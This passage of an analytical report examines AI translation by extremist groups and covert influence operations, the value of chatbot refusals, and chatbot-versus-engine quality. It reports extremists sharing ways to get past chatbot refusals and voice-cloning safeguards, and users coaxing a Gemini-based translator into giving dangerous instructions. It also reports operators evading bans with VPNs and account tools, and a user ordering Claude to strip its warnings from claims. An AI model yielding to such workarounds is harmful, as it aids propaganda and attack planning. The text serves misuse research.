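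Both well-documented cases are translations into English, a language for which Islamic State and neo-Nazi networks already had translators. AI should matter more for languages in which a group has no volunteers. Whisper cannot translate into those languages because it translates only into English, and Bolpagni notes that it also handles less common languages poorly. A chatbot can translate into more languages, but a group with no one who reads the target language cannot judge the translation.

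The only judgment of quality in either case is praise from the Islamic State supporter, who had an obvious reason to be enthusiastic. Whisper makes mistakes on specialized subjects, and Islamic State's editorials are full of religious vocabulary. Bolpagni notes that users can fine-tune the model to reduce these errors, but does not report any supporter doing so.

A mistake in a religious text could damage a group's standing with its supporters. Glazzard and colleagues argue that jihadist movements prize authoritative religious sources and are unlikely to accept that an algorithm can speak for God. They borrow the idea of a "legitimacy hazard", in which supporters respect a group less because it relies on AI, from the researchers Baele and Brace. This hazard is probably weaker for translation than for an AI-written sermon, because a human leader is still the author. The supporter who praised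 the subtitles evidently did not mind the use of AI, though a misquoted verse might have changed that.

The change would not be very hard to measure, because Islamic State's newspaper appears every week. A researcher could record how many languages each editorial is translated into, how many days each version takes and how many errors a fluent reader finds. Comparing issues from before and after supporters took up AI would show whether output had grown. This would be better evidence than exists now, but it would not prove that AI was the cause, because the number of volunteers also changes.

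### Whether more translations mean more recruits

Alexe argues that the Hitler videos gradually make his ideas seem normal. She cites commenters on the videos who call Hitler a "Prophet" or claim that the Allies lied about him. Their comments show that the videos attract sympathizers, who may then encourage each other, but not how many of them already held these views before watching.

Glazzard and colleagues expect AI-made and AI-translated propaganda to have a limited effect, at least in the near term. People choose what to pay attention to and interpret it through their existing beliefs, so exposure to a message rarely converts anyone by itself. Attention is also scarce, and if AI lets everyone produce more material, extremists have to compete with more content, including material meant to counter them.

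This argument is stronger against the idea of mass conversion than against concern about translation. A person who already sympathizes with a group but cannot read Arabic only needs to understand the material, so a translation may matter more to them than its general persuasive power would suggest. It matters less if the group's volunteers would have translated the same text anyway, as they regularly do for English.

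Other researchers also expect gradual change. Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI makes the worst imaginable attacks more serious but only moderately worsens more likely problems such as propaganda. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning without transforming terrorism overnight. Both judgments are about AI as a whole, of which translation is only a small part.

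### Manuals and operational advice

The newspaper editorial, Hitler's speeches and, as far as anyone can tell, the messages that SITE describes are harmful expression. None of these cases shows an extremist using AI to translate hazardous instructions. Volunteers may well translate such instructions without AI, since the hubs circulate jihadist material in general, and the two kinds of text are not always separate. The Media Line describes guides in the style of al-Qaeda's magazine *Inspire* that combine ideological arguments with step-by-step instructions for simple attacks, so anyone who translates a whole guide translates both.

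A translated manual would help more with some attacks than with others. Of the 45 completed, failed and foiled terrorist attacks that EU countries reported for 2025, Europol classifies 15 as stabbings and 11 as bombings. Bombings require more instruction than stabbings, which require hardly any, and Europol says that people preparing attacks continued to rely on online manuals.

Extremists get operational help from chatbots, apparently by asking for it directly rather than for translations. In July 2026, HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* described a Cambridge study based on 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. The former members said both of its main factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots for weapons support, planning and security. DW adds that the group used them to service weapons and troubleshoot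 problems.

The study challenges the view that jihadists have been slow to adopt AI. Two months earlier, Glazzard and colleagues had cited the researcher Thomas Hegghammer, who thought jihadists in particular did not appear to be using generative AI because they had no operational need for it. Former members may exaggerate or misremember, but their accounts are firsthand, whereas outsiders mainly see what a group publishes. Outsiders could therefore miss private translations, such as when a fighter pastes a foreign manual into a chatbot for personal use.

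Chatbots can also answer questions about a step the reader does not understand, which a translated manual cannot do. In *AI Chatbots Emerge As New Terror Planning Tools For Al-Qaeda*, Prior (2026) reports that Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, contrasts finding a bomb-making manual with having a "bomb-making coach". OpenAI tries to separate these two kinds of help with its translation rule, which lets a model translate instructions but not clarify them.

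### Whether a refusal has ever mattered

There is no publicly known case in which a chatbot's refusal demonstrably stopped or delayed an extremist's translation. In the two cases where the tool is known, no chatbot could have refused, because the tools were Whisper and a voice-cloning service. After users of an anonymous message board cloned public figures' voices in early 2023 to read from *Mein Kampf*, ElevenLabs added safeguards, including account monitoring and checks that people had consented to the use of their voices. A consent check suits these videos better than a rule about harmful text because it can block a clone of Hitler's voice whatever the words are. According to Alexe, however, extremists have continued to get around the company's protections.

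The closest thing to evidence that refusals have an effect comes from Europol. It reports that much of extremists' AI-generated material is hateful but legal, which it attributes to developers training most tools not to create illegal content. That may be right, but the platforms' rules could produce the same pattern. The makers of the Hitler videos left out Nazi symbols to avoid moderation software, and they would have had that reason even if their AI tools had never refused anything.

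Some extremists evidently run into refusals, because they share ways around them. Prior reports that researchers at Moonshot, an organization that works against online extremism, saw users exchange prompts and strategies for getting chatbots to give the replies they wanted, and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Prior does not say that the users wanted translations. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) tested 27 models with almost 2,500 prompts based on terrorist misuse, all in English, and reports no separate result for translation.

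Outsiders would also find it hard to tell when a refusal had worked. Extremists publish the translations they finish, but a supporter whom a chatbot refuses can try another model or an ordinary translation engine without telling anyone. The company that runs the chatbot is better placed to notice, since its records can include both the refused request and what the same user tried next.

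## Influence operations that translate with chatbots

Influence operations are political campaigns that try to shape opinion while hiding who runs them. Some have used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to translate articles for foreign audiences, and the companies behind these chatbots have published some of what they found in their records. The articles are mostly ordinary political writing, much milder than the propaganda that Islamic State supporters translate. A model has little reason to refuse to translate them, so the companies look for suspicious accounts and ban them.

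### Three campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations, at least two of which translated material. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a network that defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina.

| Operators | Languages | Source material | How the company found them | Known audience |
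|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian state-media staff (Anthropic) | Romanian to Russian; Telegram posts into Latin American Spanish | News, polls, opposition politicians' posts | Internal detection | About 2,000 views for one Telegram post |
| Iranian state propaganda bodies (Anthropic) | Six, including Arabic, Urdu and Malay | Government intelligence bulletins | Internal investigation | Channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards; no view counts |
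| Rudnev's defenders (OpenAI) | Russian to Argentinian Spanish | Articles about his case | OpenAI does not say | Fewer than ten reactions to a typical Facebook post; some articles on Argentinian news sites |

The Russian state-media case involved four accounts. One belonged to a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who used Claude to turn Romanian-language news into Russian articles for Sputnik's Telegram channel and the news agency RIA Novosti. A contractor had Claude write up material from Telegram channels in Spanish for Sputnik's Latin American service. The work mixed translation with rewriting. In one Russian state-media operation, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

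Besides translating, the Iranian operators also turned official bulletins into posts that seemed to come from foreign writers or ordinary citizens, and they planned to expand to 20 languages. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so they used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their location. But they repeatedly named their employers and locations in their conversations with Claude.

The Rudnev network is the plainest example of translation. Its members worked from several countries, and most of them wrote to ChatGPT in Russian. They had it translate Russian articles about the case into Argentinian Spanish, then published some of these on Facebook pages that posed as local news outlets. Other accounts in the network generated comments on the articles to make the campaign look popular. The network also needed translation to run its own team. It had hired an operator in Pakistan who worked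 in English, and one of the Russian speakers asked ChatGPT to translate a set of working instructions into English, apparently for that operator's colleague.

Influence operations were already using chatbots to translate in 2024. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Doppelganger, an operation that the US Treasury has linked to the Kremlin, used OpenAI's tools to translate articles from Russian into English and French. Google (2025) later listed Doppelganger among the Russian operations that used Gemini. Iranian groups used Gemini to translate news-like articles, and asked it to explain particular phrases and help make their text sound like a native English speaker's.

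### Harmless text with a false author

Most of this material looks harmless one sentence at a time. The requests from Iranian operators that Google lists include translations into Farsi of texts about human rights, international law and the Iranian election, and of news about the US economy. Rudnev's lawyer or a reporter might also want a Spanish translation of an article that calls Rudnev innocent.

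The harm comes from how the operators publish the text. The people running El Horizonte, one of the Rudnev network's Facebook pages, claimed to have an editorial office in Argentina but managed the page from Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. If Rudnev's supporters had published the same articles under their own names, that would have been ordinary advocacy. A model given only an article and an instruction to translate it cannot determine whether the article will be published openly or under a false identity.

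A weapons manual is different because its instructions are dangerous no matter who publishes them or under what name. A model can recognize that danger from the text alone, so a developer can train it to refuse to translate such manuals, whatever the developer decides about user-supplied text in general.

Some of the operators' internal documents did show what they were doing. The Rudnev network wanted an English translation of instructions on how many posts to publish each day and how to make fake accounts look convincing. A user connected to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for potential clients, including running social media accounts and a network of amplifiers. OpenAI reports no refusal in either case. A model could reasonably have refused both requests based on the text, though this would have hindered the operators' office work more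 than their publishing.

The refusals that the companies report concern other kinds of requests, in which the harm was clear from the request itself. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. It also refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). In a pro-Russian operation in the Central African Republic, Claude refused a request to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them.

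### Looking for patterns across accounts

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an approach based on patterns of behavior instead of isolated exchanges with a model. This works better against covert campaigns that use chatbots to translate. If one in 10,000 accounts that translate political news from Russian into Spanish belonged to such a campaign, for example, a model that refused all such requests would turn away 9,999 legitimate users for every operator.

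Now suppose the company flags accounts whose output appears word for word online under several supposedly unrelated names. If 90 percent of the operators' accounts match but only one in 100,000 of the others do, about nine in ten flagged accounts will belong to operators. This check requires information about where the text went, which the model does not get from a translation request.

In the Rybar case, OpenAI found that a user had generated seven short English posts with a single prompt, and that six of them appeared on X under six different accounts. In the Rudnev network, some users produced articles while others produced comments praising them, so the deception was easier to see when investigators looked at the accounts together.

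Many investigations begin with a tip. A tip from Meta helped OpenAI find a user, probably in Russia, who wrote articles about African politics under the name of an apparently fictitious academic. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to the Central African operation. After identifying an operation, Anthropic bans its accounts, trains its detection systems on the behavior it found, and often gives other companies the web addresses and account names involved.

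Operators who use a chatbot to hide their native language from readers reveal it to the company that runs the chatbot, which gives the company a clue to who they are. A reader in Buenos Aires sees only the Spanish article, but OpenAI can see that the person who requested it wrote in Russian. Operators can avoid this by running a model on their own computers. The user who wanted to smear Takaichi described a wider Chinese effort that used local copies of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen.

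This kind of detection requires companies to make political judgments about their users. The broadcaster WDBO's coverage of Anthropic's findings quotes an objection to making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. The judgment is difficult in the Russian state-media case because Sputnik and RT are openly state outlets, and some of the users Anthropic banned were producing their regular output. Anthropic has a stronger case against the contractor, who also supplied a Telegram channel that passed off Kremlin-aligned material as independent local commentary.

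### What happened after the bans

Determined operators can often regain access. Anthropic found a Kenyan political campaign after a warning from OpenAI about someone who had returned to OpenAI's platform. One person in Bangladesh who mass-produced false news in Bengali went through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects that person to try again.

Software makes it easier to replace a banned account. In May 2026, Google described tools that register accounts automatically and others that pool many accounts behind a single connection. The groups it named carry out hacking rather than influence operations, but influence operators could use the same tools. Operators in Russia and China already use VPNs to reach ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in either country, so they have practice at evading restrictions.

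A campaign can also continue without the chatbot. About two weeks after ChatGPT refused to plan the operation against Takaichi, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found matching posts online that its models did not appear to have written. According to the user, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The removals probably hurt the campaign more than the refusal, which had not stopped it from starting.

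Doppelganger has also survived repeated exposure. *The Bear Necessities* (Sadowski and Wahlstrom, 2026), a Google analysis of pro-Russian influence operations, reports that the operation kept changing its web domains to get around disruption. Doppelganger also used Gemini. It may have moved there after OpenAI acted, but it could equally have been using both chatbots at once.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports what Rudnev's defenders or the Russian state-media staff did next. The state-media staff probably lost little besides some speed, because they had used Claude in newsrooms that already had editors and established ways to publish.

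### Translation compared with other uses

Translation is a common task in these operations but seldom the main one. Iranian groups sent three quarters of the prompts that Google linked to influence operations, and they used Gemini to write and rewrite articles as well as to translate. Pro-Chinese groups mostly did research. Google does not say what share of the prompts were for translation. Microsoft (2026), an annual security report mainly about cyberattacks, mentions neither translation nor influence operations in its ten main takeaways.

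Chatbots can also make a separate translation step unnecessary. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's June report wrote their prompts in Chinese and asked for English posts in the voices of invented Americans, including complaints that data centers were raising electricity bills. Because they asked for the posts directly, a model that refused to translate propaganda would hinder them only slightly if it still wrote English posts on request.

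Code may extend what a small team can do even further than translation does, because software can distribute everything the team produces, while translating an article adds only one more article. The same Chinese operators asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage activity on several social media platforms. According to Anthropic, a Turkish company used Claude to build and run a system of about 1,000 fake accounts aimed mainly at Malaysian users.

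Translation seems to matter most in live conversation. Anthropic describes someone aligned with the Chinese government who knew no Arabic but used Claude to try to recruit informants in Syria and to translate their replies as they arrived. In one fraud OpenAI investigated, the scammers' most common use of ChatGPT was translating messages to and from their victims. Someone trying to win a stranger's trust has to reply quickly and in convincing language, whereas people running a campaign can wait a day for a translated article.

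### The errors that give a campaign away

Awkward language has long helped investigators identify foreign campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) gives an example from the website of the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community and claims to be based in Israel. An article on the site refers to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans called that government the traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colors, and *svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light". OpenAI concluded that someone had probably machine-translated a text written by a Slavic speaker.

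OpenAI's models had not produced that article. The Russian operators did use ChatGPT to write social media posts that promoted the site, and they told it to hide any linguistic signs that they were Russian. OpenAI does not report how many errors the posts contained, so it is unclear whether the chatbot fixed the campaign's language problem. Comparing the posts with the article would also be uneven, because a short post offers fewer chances for a mistake than a long article about German politics.

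As far as OpenAI could tell, the campaign against Takaichi improved its Japanese without ChatGPT. Within weeks, it replaced its first Japanese hashtag, which meant "right-wing symbiont", with a more idiomatic version. A Japanese speaker or another model could have made the correction.

Chatbots also leave traces, such as the em dashes that many readers associate with AI writing. Operators in the Rudnev network and the African campaign removed them. A news site in Ghana published one article with garbled sentences because someone had taken out the dashes. An investigator can now notice the missing punctuation in that article, much as they might once have noticed a Russian turn of phrase.

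Reporting on phishing is more definite. Security Affairs, a trade publication, reports that attackers use language models to write messages without the poor grammar that used to be a warning sign. This advantage may not carry over to influence operations, because a phishing email only has to fool one person for a few minutes, while researchers can study a fake news site for months and compare all its articles.

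### Whether translation widened the audience

Most of the material that Anthropic found drew little or no response from real people. A French advertising agency used Claude to write and rewrite news for about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified got almost no visible engagement. Publishing in many languages evidently did not bring the agency readers, although Anthropic says it disrupted the operation before the agency could build an audience.

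Both companies measure reach with the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (content confined to a single community on one platform) to six. OpenAI placed the Rudnev campaign at the low end of category four because regional news sites in Argentina appear to have published some of its articles. The campaign's Facebook pages typically had only a few hundred followers. The scale measures how far material spread, so a campaign can score four even if few people read its material or were persuaded by it.

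Distribution seems to have affected audience size much more than language did. All six Rybar-linked posts on X came from the same prompt, but the most viewed had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 on an account with 827. Anthropic likewise found that the material reached the widest genuine audiences where state media broadcast it on radio and television.

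These figures do not isolate the effect of translation. The Rudnev articles had to be translated to reach many Argentinians, but a member of the network who knew Spanish might have done the work instead of a chatbot. A better test would have the same accounts publish comparable articles, some translated by people and some by a chatbot, and compare the responses.

The companies are the main source for these accounts of misuse of their own products. They have an interest in appearing vigilant and in finding that the misuse achieved little. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, so they are a poor guide to how common translation is. OpenAI has a stake in the subject of its June report, which concerned campaigns against American data centers and against OpenAI itself. Outsiders can examine the published posts and count reactions to them, but only the companies can see the prompts.

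FDD's *America’s Adversaries Use AI for Malign Influence, But Not to Great Effect* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, reaches much the same conclusion as Google about the limited effect of AI, but it relies on Google's findings and so does not add independent evidence.

Anthropic's strongest claim about the benefit to operators is that Claude let one member of a state-media team produce far more than that person could have alone. This is plausible, but few newsrooms work without any help. How much Claude added depends on what the same person could have produced with an ordinary translation engine, and Anthropic does not make that comparison.

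## Google Translate and other dedicated engines as the alternative to a chatbot

A user whose chatbot refuses to translate a harmful text can paste it into a dedicated translation engine, which isn't trained to refuse. The effect of the refusal therefore depends on how much worse the engine translates than the chatbot. In recent tests, the difference in quality was small for English to Serbian and large for English to Icelandic. The comparison has become less clear since December 2025, when Google began using its Gemini models in Google Translate.

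### Why an engine has no refusals

A dedicated engine learns from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) lists typical sources of such pairs, including the European Parliament, the United Nations, TED talks and subtitles. The paper reports the results of an annual competition at WMT, the main conference on machine translation.

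One part of the engine, the encoder, turns the source sentence into lists of numbers. Another part, the decoder, uses those numbers to produce the translation one word or word fragment at a time. Training adjusts both parts to increase this quantity:

*L = Σ log p(y | x, t)*

Here *x* is a source sentence, *t* is the target language and *y* is the translation in the training data. Training improves the engine's score by making *y* more probable, whatever the sentence is about. When Fu and colleagues trained Llama to refuse, their formula had a second sum that paired harmful documents with refusals, which an engine's training lacks.

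A refusal could get into the training data by accident, for example if a website had published a chatbot's apology in place of a translation. Developers would probably discard it, because they filter out pairs whose halves do not match. The WMT organizers supply quality scores for this purpose.

An engine also takes no instructions beyond the user's choice of languages, and it treats everything in the text box as source text. If the text is a question about making a bomb, the engine produces the same question in another language. It can still fail for reasons unrelated to whether the text is harmful. In the 2025 competition, systems that were supposed to translate into Maasai often produced Swahili instead.

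### Terms of use, filters and offline engines

A company that runs an online engine can prohibit illegal uses in its terms, but someone who breaks the terms still gets the translation and risks losing their account at most. To stop the translation itself, the company would need something like a moderation classifier that checks the text first.

Google Translate does not seem to have had a strict filter of this kind, since Hawkins's and Jan's teams both relied on it to translate harmful text. It may still have blocked an occasional text without disrupting their work, and their experience is evidence only about Google's engine.

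No company can filter an engine that runs on the user's own computer. Meta's NLLB-200, which covers about 200 languages, is free to download. The 3.3-billion-parameter version in the 2025 competition takes up about 7 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on a good home computer. Its translations are often mediocre. *FiRE* (2026), a study of how people rank translations into Chinese, used a smaller version of NLLB alongside GPT-4o, DeepL and three other systems. It included fewer translations from NLLB because that model was so much weaker than the rest.

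A chatbot model small enough to run at home is not necessarily better, though. *Evaluating Prompt Scope and Demonstration Similarity in Local LLM Machine Translation* (2026) compared several such models with NLLB and OPUS-MT, another family of free engines. The best chatbot scored below the best engine in every target language on chrF++, which measures how many sequences of letters and words a translation shares with a human one. The average difference was 2.55 points for Romance languages and 7.26 for Germanic ones. The difference for Spanish, 0.38 points, could be chance. The engines' lead was less clear on COMET, a measure trained on human judgments, where the chatbot was slightly ahead in French, though again not significantly.

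### Calculating the counterfactual gain

This formula gives the requester's counterfactual gain:

*G = V(c) − max V(a)*

*V(c)* is the value of the chatbot's translation to the requester, and *max V(a)* is the value of the best translation available elsewhere. A convenient measure of value is the probability that the translation is good enough for the requester's purpose. The table applies the formula to two language pairs, using invented probabilities.

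| | German to English | Amharic to English |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Online engine | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Offline engine | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| **Gain over the best engine** | **0.03** | **0.35** |
| Another chatbot that does not refuse | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| **Gain if that chatbot is available** | **0.01** | **0.05** |

If the chatbot refuses to translate a German text into English for 100 people, and all of them turn to the online engine, three end up without a usable translation. For Amharic, 35 do. The Amharic figure falls to five if another company's chatbot will translate the text, as Qwen3 did for nearly all of Chu's harmful texts.

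In this example, a stricter rule would prevent five usable Amharic translations if one developer adopted it and 35 if all developers did. Open models like Qwen3 are already in circulation, so the smaller figure is probably closer to the truth for languages those models know well.

How much a chatbot adds over a dedicated engine also depends on the user's purpose. Someone who wants the gist of an extremist newspaper may be satisfied with clumsy English, so an engine is nearly as useful as a chatbot. An engine is much less useful to a propagandist who wants to pass as a native speaker.

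### Chatbots and engines compared by language

In WMT's 2025 competition, human annotators evaluated translations for 16 language pairs. They marked the errors in each passage and, for most pairs, scored it from 0 to 100. The organizers chose texts for their difficulty. They entered several chatbots themselves, along with NLLB and three commercial translation services whose names they withheld.

The table shows the six pairs in which people rated one of those services, labeled ONLINE-B. The last column is the best chatbot's score minus the better engine's.

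| From English to | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 | ONLINE-B | NLLB | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 94.2 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 53.5 | 3.6 |
| Japanese | 85.8 | 83.7 | 79.3 | 78.0 | not rated | 7.8 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 72.2 | 53.0 | 60.2 | not rated | 18.6 |
| Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 67.2 | 75.6 | 19.3 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 68.0 | 47.8 | 51.8 | 24.1 | 25.8 |
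| Egyptian Arabic | 60.6 | 77.0 | 55.7 | 1.7 | not rated | 75.3 |

For Serbian, a user whose request Gemini refused could have switched to a dedicated engine with little loss of quality. ONLINE-B scored higher than the professional human translation, which got 88.7. For Icelandic, switching would have produced a much worse translation.

How well a dedicated engine serves a refused user depends heavily on which chatbot refused. Claude 4 scored below ONLINE-B in both Estonian and Icelandic, so a user it refused would have been better off with the engine. The best engine also varies by language. In Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, the free NLLB beat the commercial service by more than eight points, so a user could have used the better engine offline.

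The large difference for Egyptian Arabic is misleading. Kocmi and colleagues note that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and the annotators evidently penalized this severely. Educated Egyptians can read the standard language, so ONLINE-B's score of 1.7 may describe a translation that would be useless for imitating an Egyptian on social media but adequate for explaining something to an educated reader.

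Using a dedicated engine instead of a chatbot would sacrifice little quality for Maasai. The best chatbot scored 9.8, and the organizers call the translations largely unusable. But the human translation scored only 9.6, and the annotators' scores for the same passages correlated at just 0.17, so the ratings may be unreliable too.

In the other ten pairs, people rated none of the three commercial services, because the organizers had used automatic scores to choose which systems people would evaluate. The services may still be good at Italian or Korean, since they may just have finished behind more than a dozen other good systems.

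A newer paper, *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), describes a translation model from the AI company Cohere and compares it with competitors on texts from WMT's 2026 competition. The results cover two open chatbot models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, and two named engines.

| Target language | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.5 397B | DeepL | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
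| German | 89.6 | 87.0 | 86.4 | 75.1 |
| French | 90.4 | 81.9 | 86.6 | 78.5 |
| Japanese | 90.9 | 81.2 | 84.6 | 71.8 |
| Hindi | 89.5 | 79.6 | 77.8 | 71.7 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 87.5 | 75.4 | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| Estonian | 53.1 | 75.6 | 81.0 | 65.6 |
| Icelandic | 41.3 | 71.4 | 67.2 | 64.2 |

DeepL scored almost 28 points higher than Gemma in Estonian and 30 points lower in Egyptian Arabic. Across all the languages tested, DeepL averaged 81.4 and Gemma 79.5, so chatbots don't always translate better. The comparison leaves out the strongest chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which would probably do better than the open models.

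Cohere has an interest in the outcome, and its model came first. The scores also come from a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, not people. When the researchers checked a similar judge against human annotators, it agreed with them on about 51 percent of translation pairs, with ties allowed as an answer. The three-point gap between Gemma and DeepL in German is therefore weak evidence, but judging errors are unlikely to explain a 28-point gap.

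Google Translate's low scores may be out of date. Google announced the Gemini version for its app and website, and a test run through the developer API could have used the older engine.

Neither WMT comparison covers translation into English, so both are more relevant to someone who writes in English for foreign readers than to someone who has found a Russian manual. Engines probably do better into English, because developers have so much English text to train on. One small test supports this for a well-served language pair. *Edustories* (2026), which presents a collection of teachers' case studies, compared Czech-to-English translations on 50 samples. GPT-5.2 preserved meaning about as well as DeepL, and the annotators found only two problems, both minor.

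### Instructions in which small errors matter

Hospitals have tested machine translation of instructions more carefully than anyone else, because a patient who goes home with the wrong dose or a missing "not" may come to harm. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) took 20 sentences that their emergency department often gave to departing patients and translated them into seven languages with Google Translate. Twenty bilingual volunteers who did not work in health care then explained in English what each translation meant.

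The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the chance that ten instructions in a row would all keep their meaning if errors were independent.

| Language | Translations that kept the meaning | Rate | Ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94 of 100 | 94% | 54% |
| Tagalog | 54 of 60 | 90% | 35% |
| Korean | 33 of 40 | 82.5% | 15% |
| Chinese | 49 of 60 | 81.7% | 13% |
| Vietnamese | 31 of 40 | 77.5% | 8% |
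| Farsi | 27 of 40 | 67.5% | 2% |
| Armenian | 22 of 40 | 55% | 0.3% |

At 82 percent accuracy per sentence, a translated procedure with ten essential steps would usually contain at least one error. This is the best argument that a translation engine is a poor substitute for a chatbot when the text is a manual.

The calculation overstates the protection, though, because readers notice many mistakes. In Armenian, advice to take ibuprofen for pain became advice to take an anti-tank missile. In Chinese, the blood thinner Coumadin became soybean. Anyone who read these sentences would know the translation was wrong and could try another engine. A wrong number looks like a correct one, so it is more dangerous to a patient and more likely to hinder an attacker.

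Many errors also do no harm. In an earlier study by Khoong and colleagues, which Taira and colleagues summarize, professional translators checked Google Translate's output. They found inaccuracies in 8 percent of the Spanish translations and 19 percent of the Chinese ones, but a potential for harm in only 2 percent of the Spanish and 8 percent of the Chinese.

The figures for individual languages are rough. The 40 Armenian judgments come from two people who read the same 20 sentences, so one bad translation could count twice. The volunteers also read English well, which may have helped them guess the intended meaning. They took part in 2019 and early 2020, and Google has changed its engine since.

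The newest replication, *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), directly compares Google Translate with two chatbots, ChatGPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers gave four sets of instructions, each 65 to 109 words long, to the versions of these tools available in September 2024. Medical translators scored the results without knowing which tool had produced them.

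| | ChatGPT-4 | Copilot | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albanian, mean total score | 31.25 | 27.75 | 23.75 |
| Portuguese, mean total score | 31 | 28.5 | 28.25 |
| Vietnamese, mean total score | 33.25 | 32.25 | 32.5 |
| Albanian texts with potential for harm, of 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Portuguese texts with potential for harm, of 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Vietnamese texts with potential for harm, of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

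Albanian was the only language in which ChatGPT's ratings were significantly better than Google Translate's. This fits the WMT results, where the chatbots' advantage was often largest in languages with less text available. But Copilot, also a chatbot, produced as many potentially harmful texts as Google Translate. With four texts and one translator per language, the study is too small to support firm conclusions.

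A translation flaw that counts as harmful for a patient may be a minor inconvenience for someone else. The translators marked texts as harmful when a tool mistranslated an abbreviation or left it unexplained. A frightened patient may not look up the abbreviation, but someone working through a weapons manual has time to.

In one study that Wu and colleagues mention, Google Translate and ChatGPT both performed about as well as professional translators on Portuguese instructions for parents of sick children. In another, ChatGPT made an unacceptable number of mistakes in Vietnamese instructions for recovery after surgery, although its Vietnamese was safe in Wu's own test. ChatGPT's advantage evidently depends on the text as well as the language.

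Manuals are much longer than a sheet of hospital instructions, and a dedicated engine did well on a long text. Cohere's researchers submitted about 9,900 words in one piece for translation into nine languages. DeepL scored 56.5, the best of any system, while Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 scored below 20. A chatbot user can get around this weakness by translating a long text in sections.

Chatbots had a clear advantage with technical vocabulary. When the researchers supplied a glossary of required terms, Gemma used them 92.1 percent of the time, DeepL 47.8 percent and Google Translate 38.1 percent. A chatbot can follow an instruction to use certain terms, but an engine can do so only if its developer has built a way to supply them. For hazardous technical documents, this may matter more than a few points of general quality, if the user already knows the right terms.

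### Google Translate's move to Gemini

On December 12, 2025, Google announced that Google Translate would use Gemini to handle idioms, slang and other phrases that depend on context. In *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*, Yao (2025) says the change began in the United States and India, for translation between English and nearly 20 languages. To support its claim of quality, the announcement cites WMT's 2025 competition, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro finished in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs.

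If the new version is as good as Gemini and never refuses, a refusal by the Gemini chatbot leaves a user almost no worse off in those languages. Yao names Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Japanese and German, for which engines were already fairly good. The announcement does not name Icelandic or Albanian, for which a better engine would make more difference.

A translator based on a chatbot model may behave like a chatbot. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* reports that users got the service to answer questions instead of translating them, and sometimes to give dangerous instructions. A dedicated engine could not have done this, because it only translates text.

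It is unknown whether the new version ever refuses to translate harmful text. Google's announcement does not discuss refusals, and nobody seems to have published a test. Gemini 3 Pro apparently refused or softened many of the texts in Chu's experiments. If Google Translate had inherited that behavior, many people would probably have encountered it. *New AI-powered live translation and language learning tools in Google Translate* (Sheets, 2025) reports that people translate around a trillion words a month with Google's products, so even if only one word in a million belonged to a refused text, refused texts would total around a million words a month.

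The incidents that The Decoder describes also suggest weak refusals, since a chatbot with normal safety training should have declined to give those instructions. But they are only a few examples of direct requests, taken from social media. A better test would be to submit the same harmful texts to Google Translate in languages that use Gemini and languages that do not, then have people who read both languages check the results for refusals and softened translations. Softening would be worse than a refusal for someone who has received a threat, because they may not notice it.

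Other companies are making the same move. All but one of the outside teams in WMT's 2025 competition used generative language models, the technology behind chatbots. Cohere built its translation model on Command A+, a general model, and kept some of the general training so that users could give it instructions. *North Small Translate* describes five training steps, which concern translation quality and following instructions, with no mention of refusals. Any refusals the general model had learned may or may not have survived this training. Llama 3.1 8B lost nearly all of its refusals to translate after similar training, both in Jan's experiments and in Meta's work on abusive posts.

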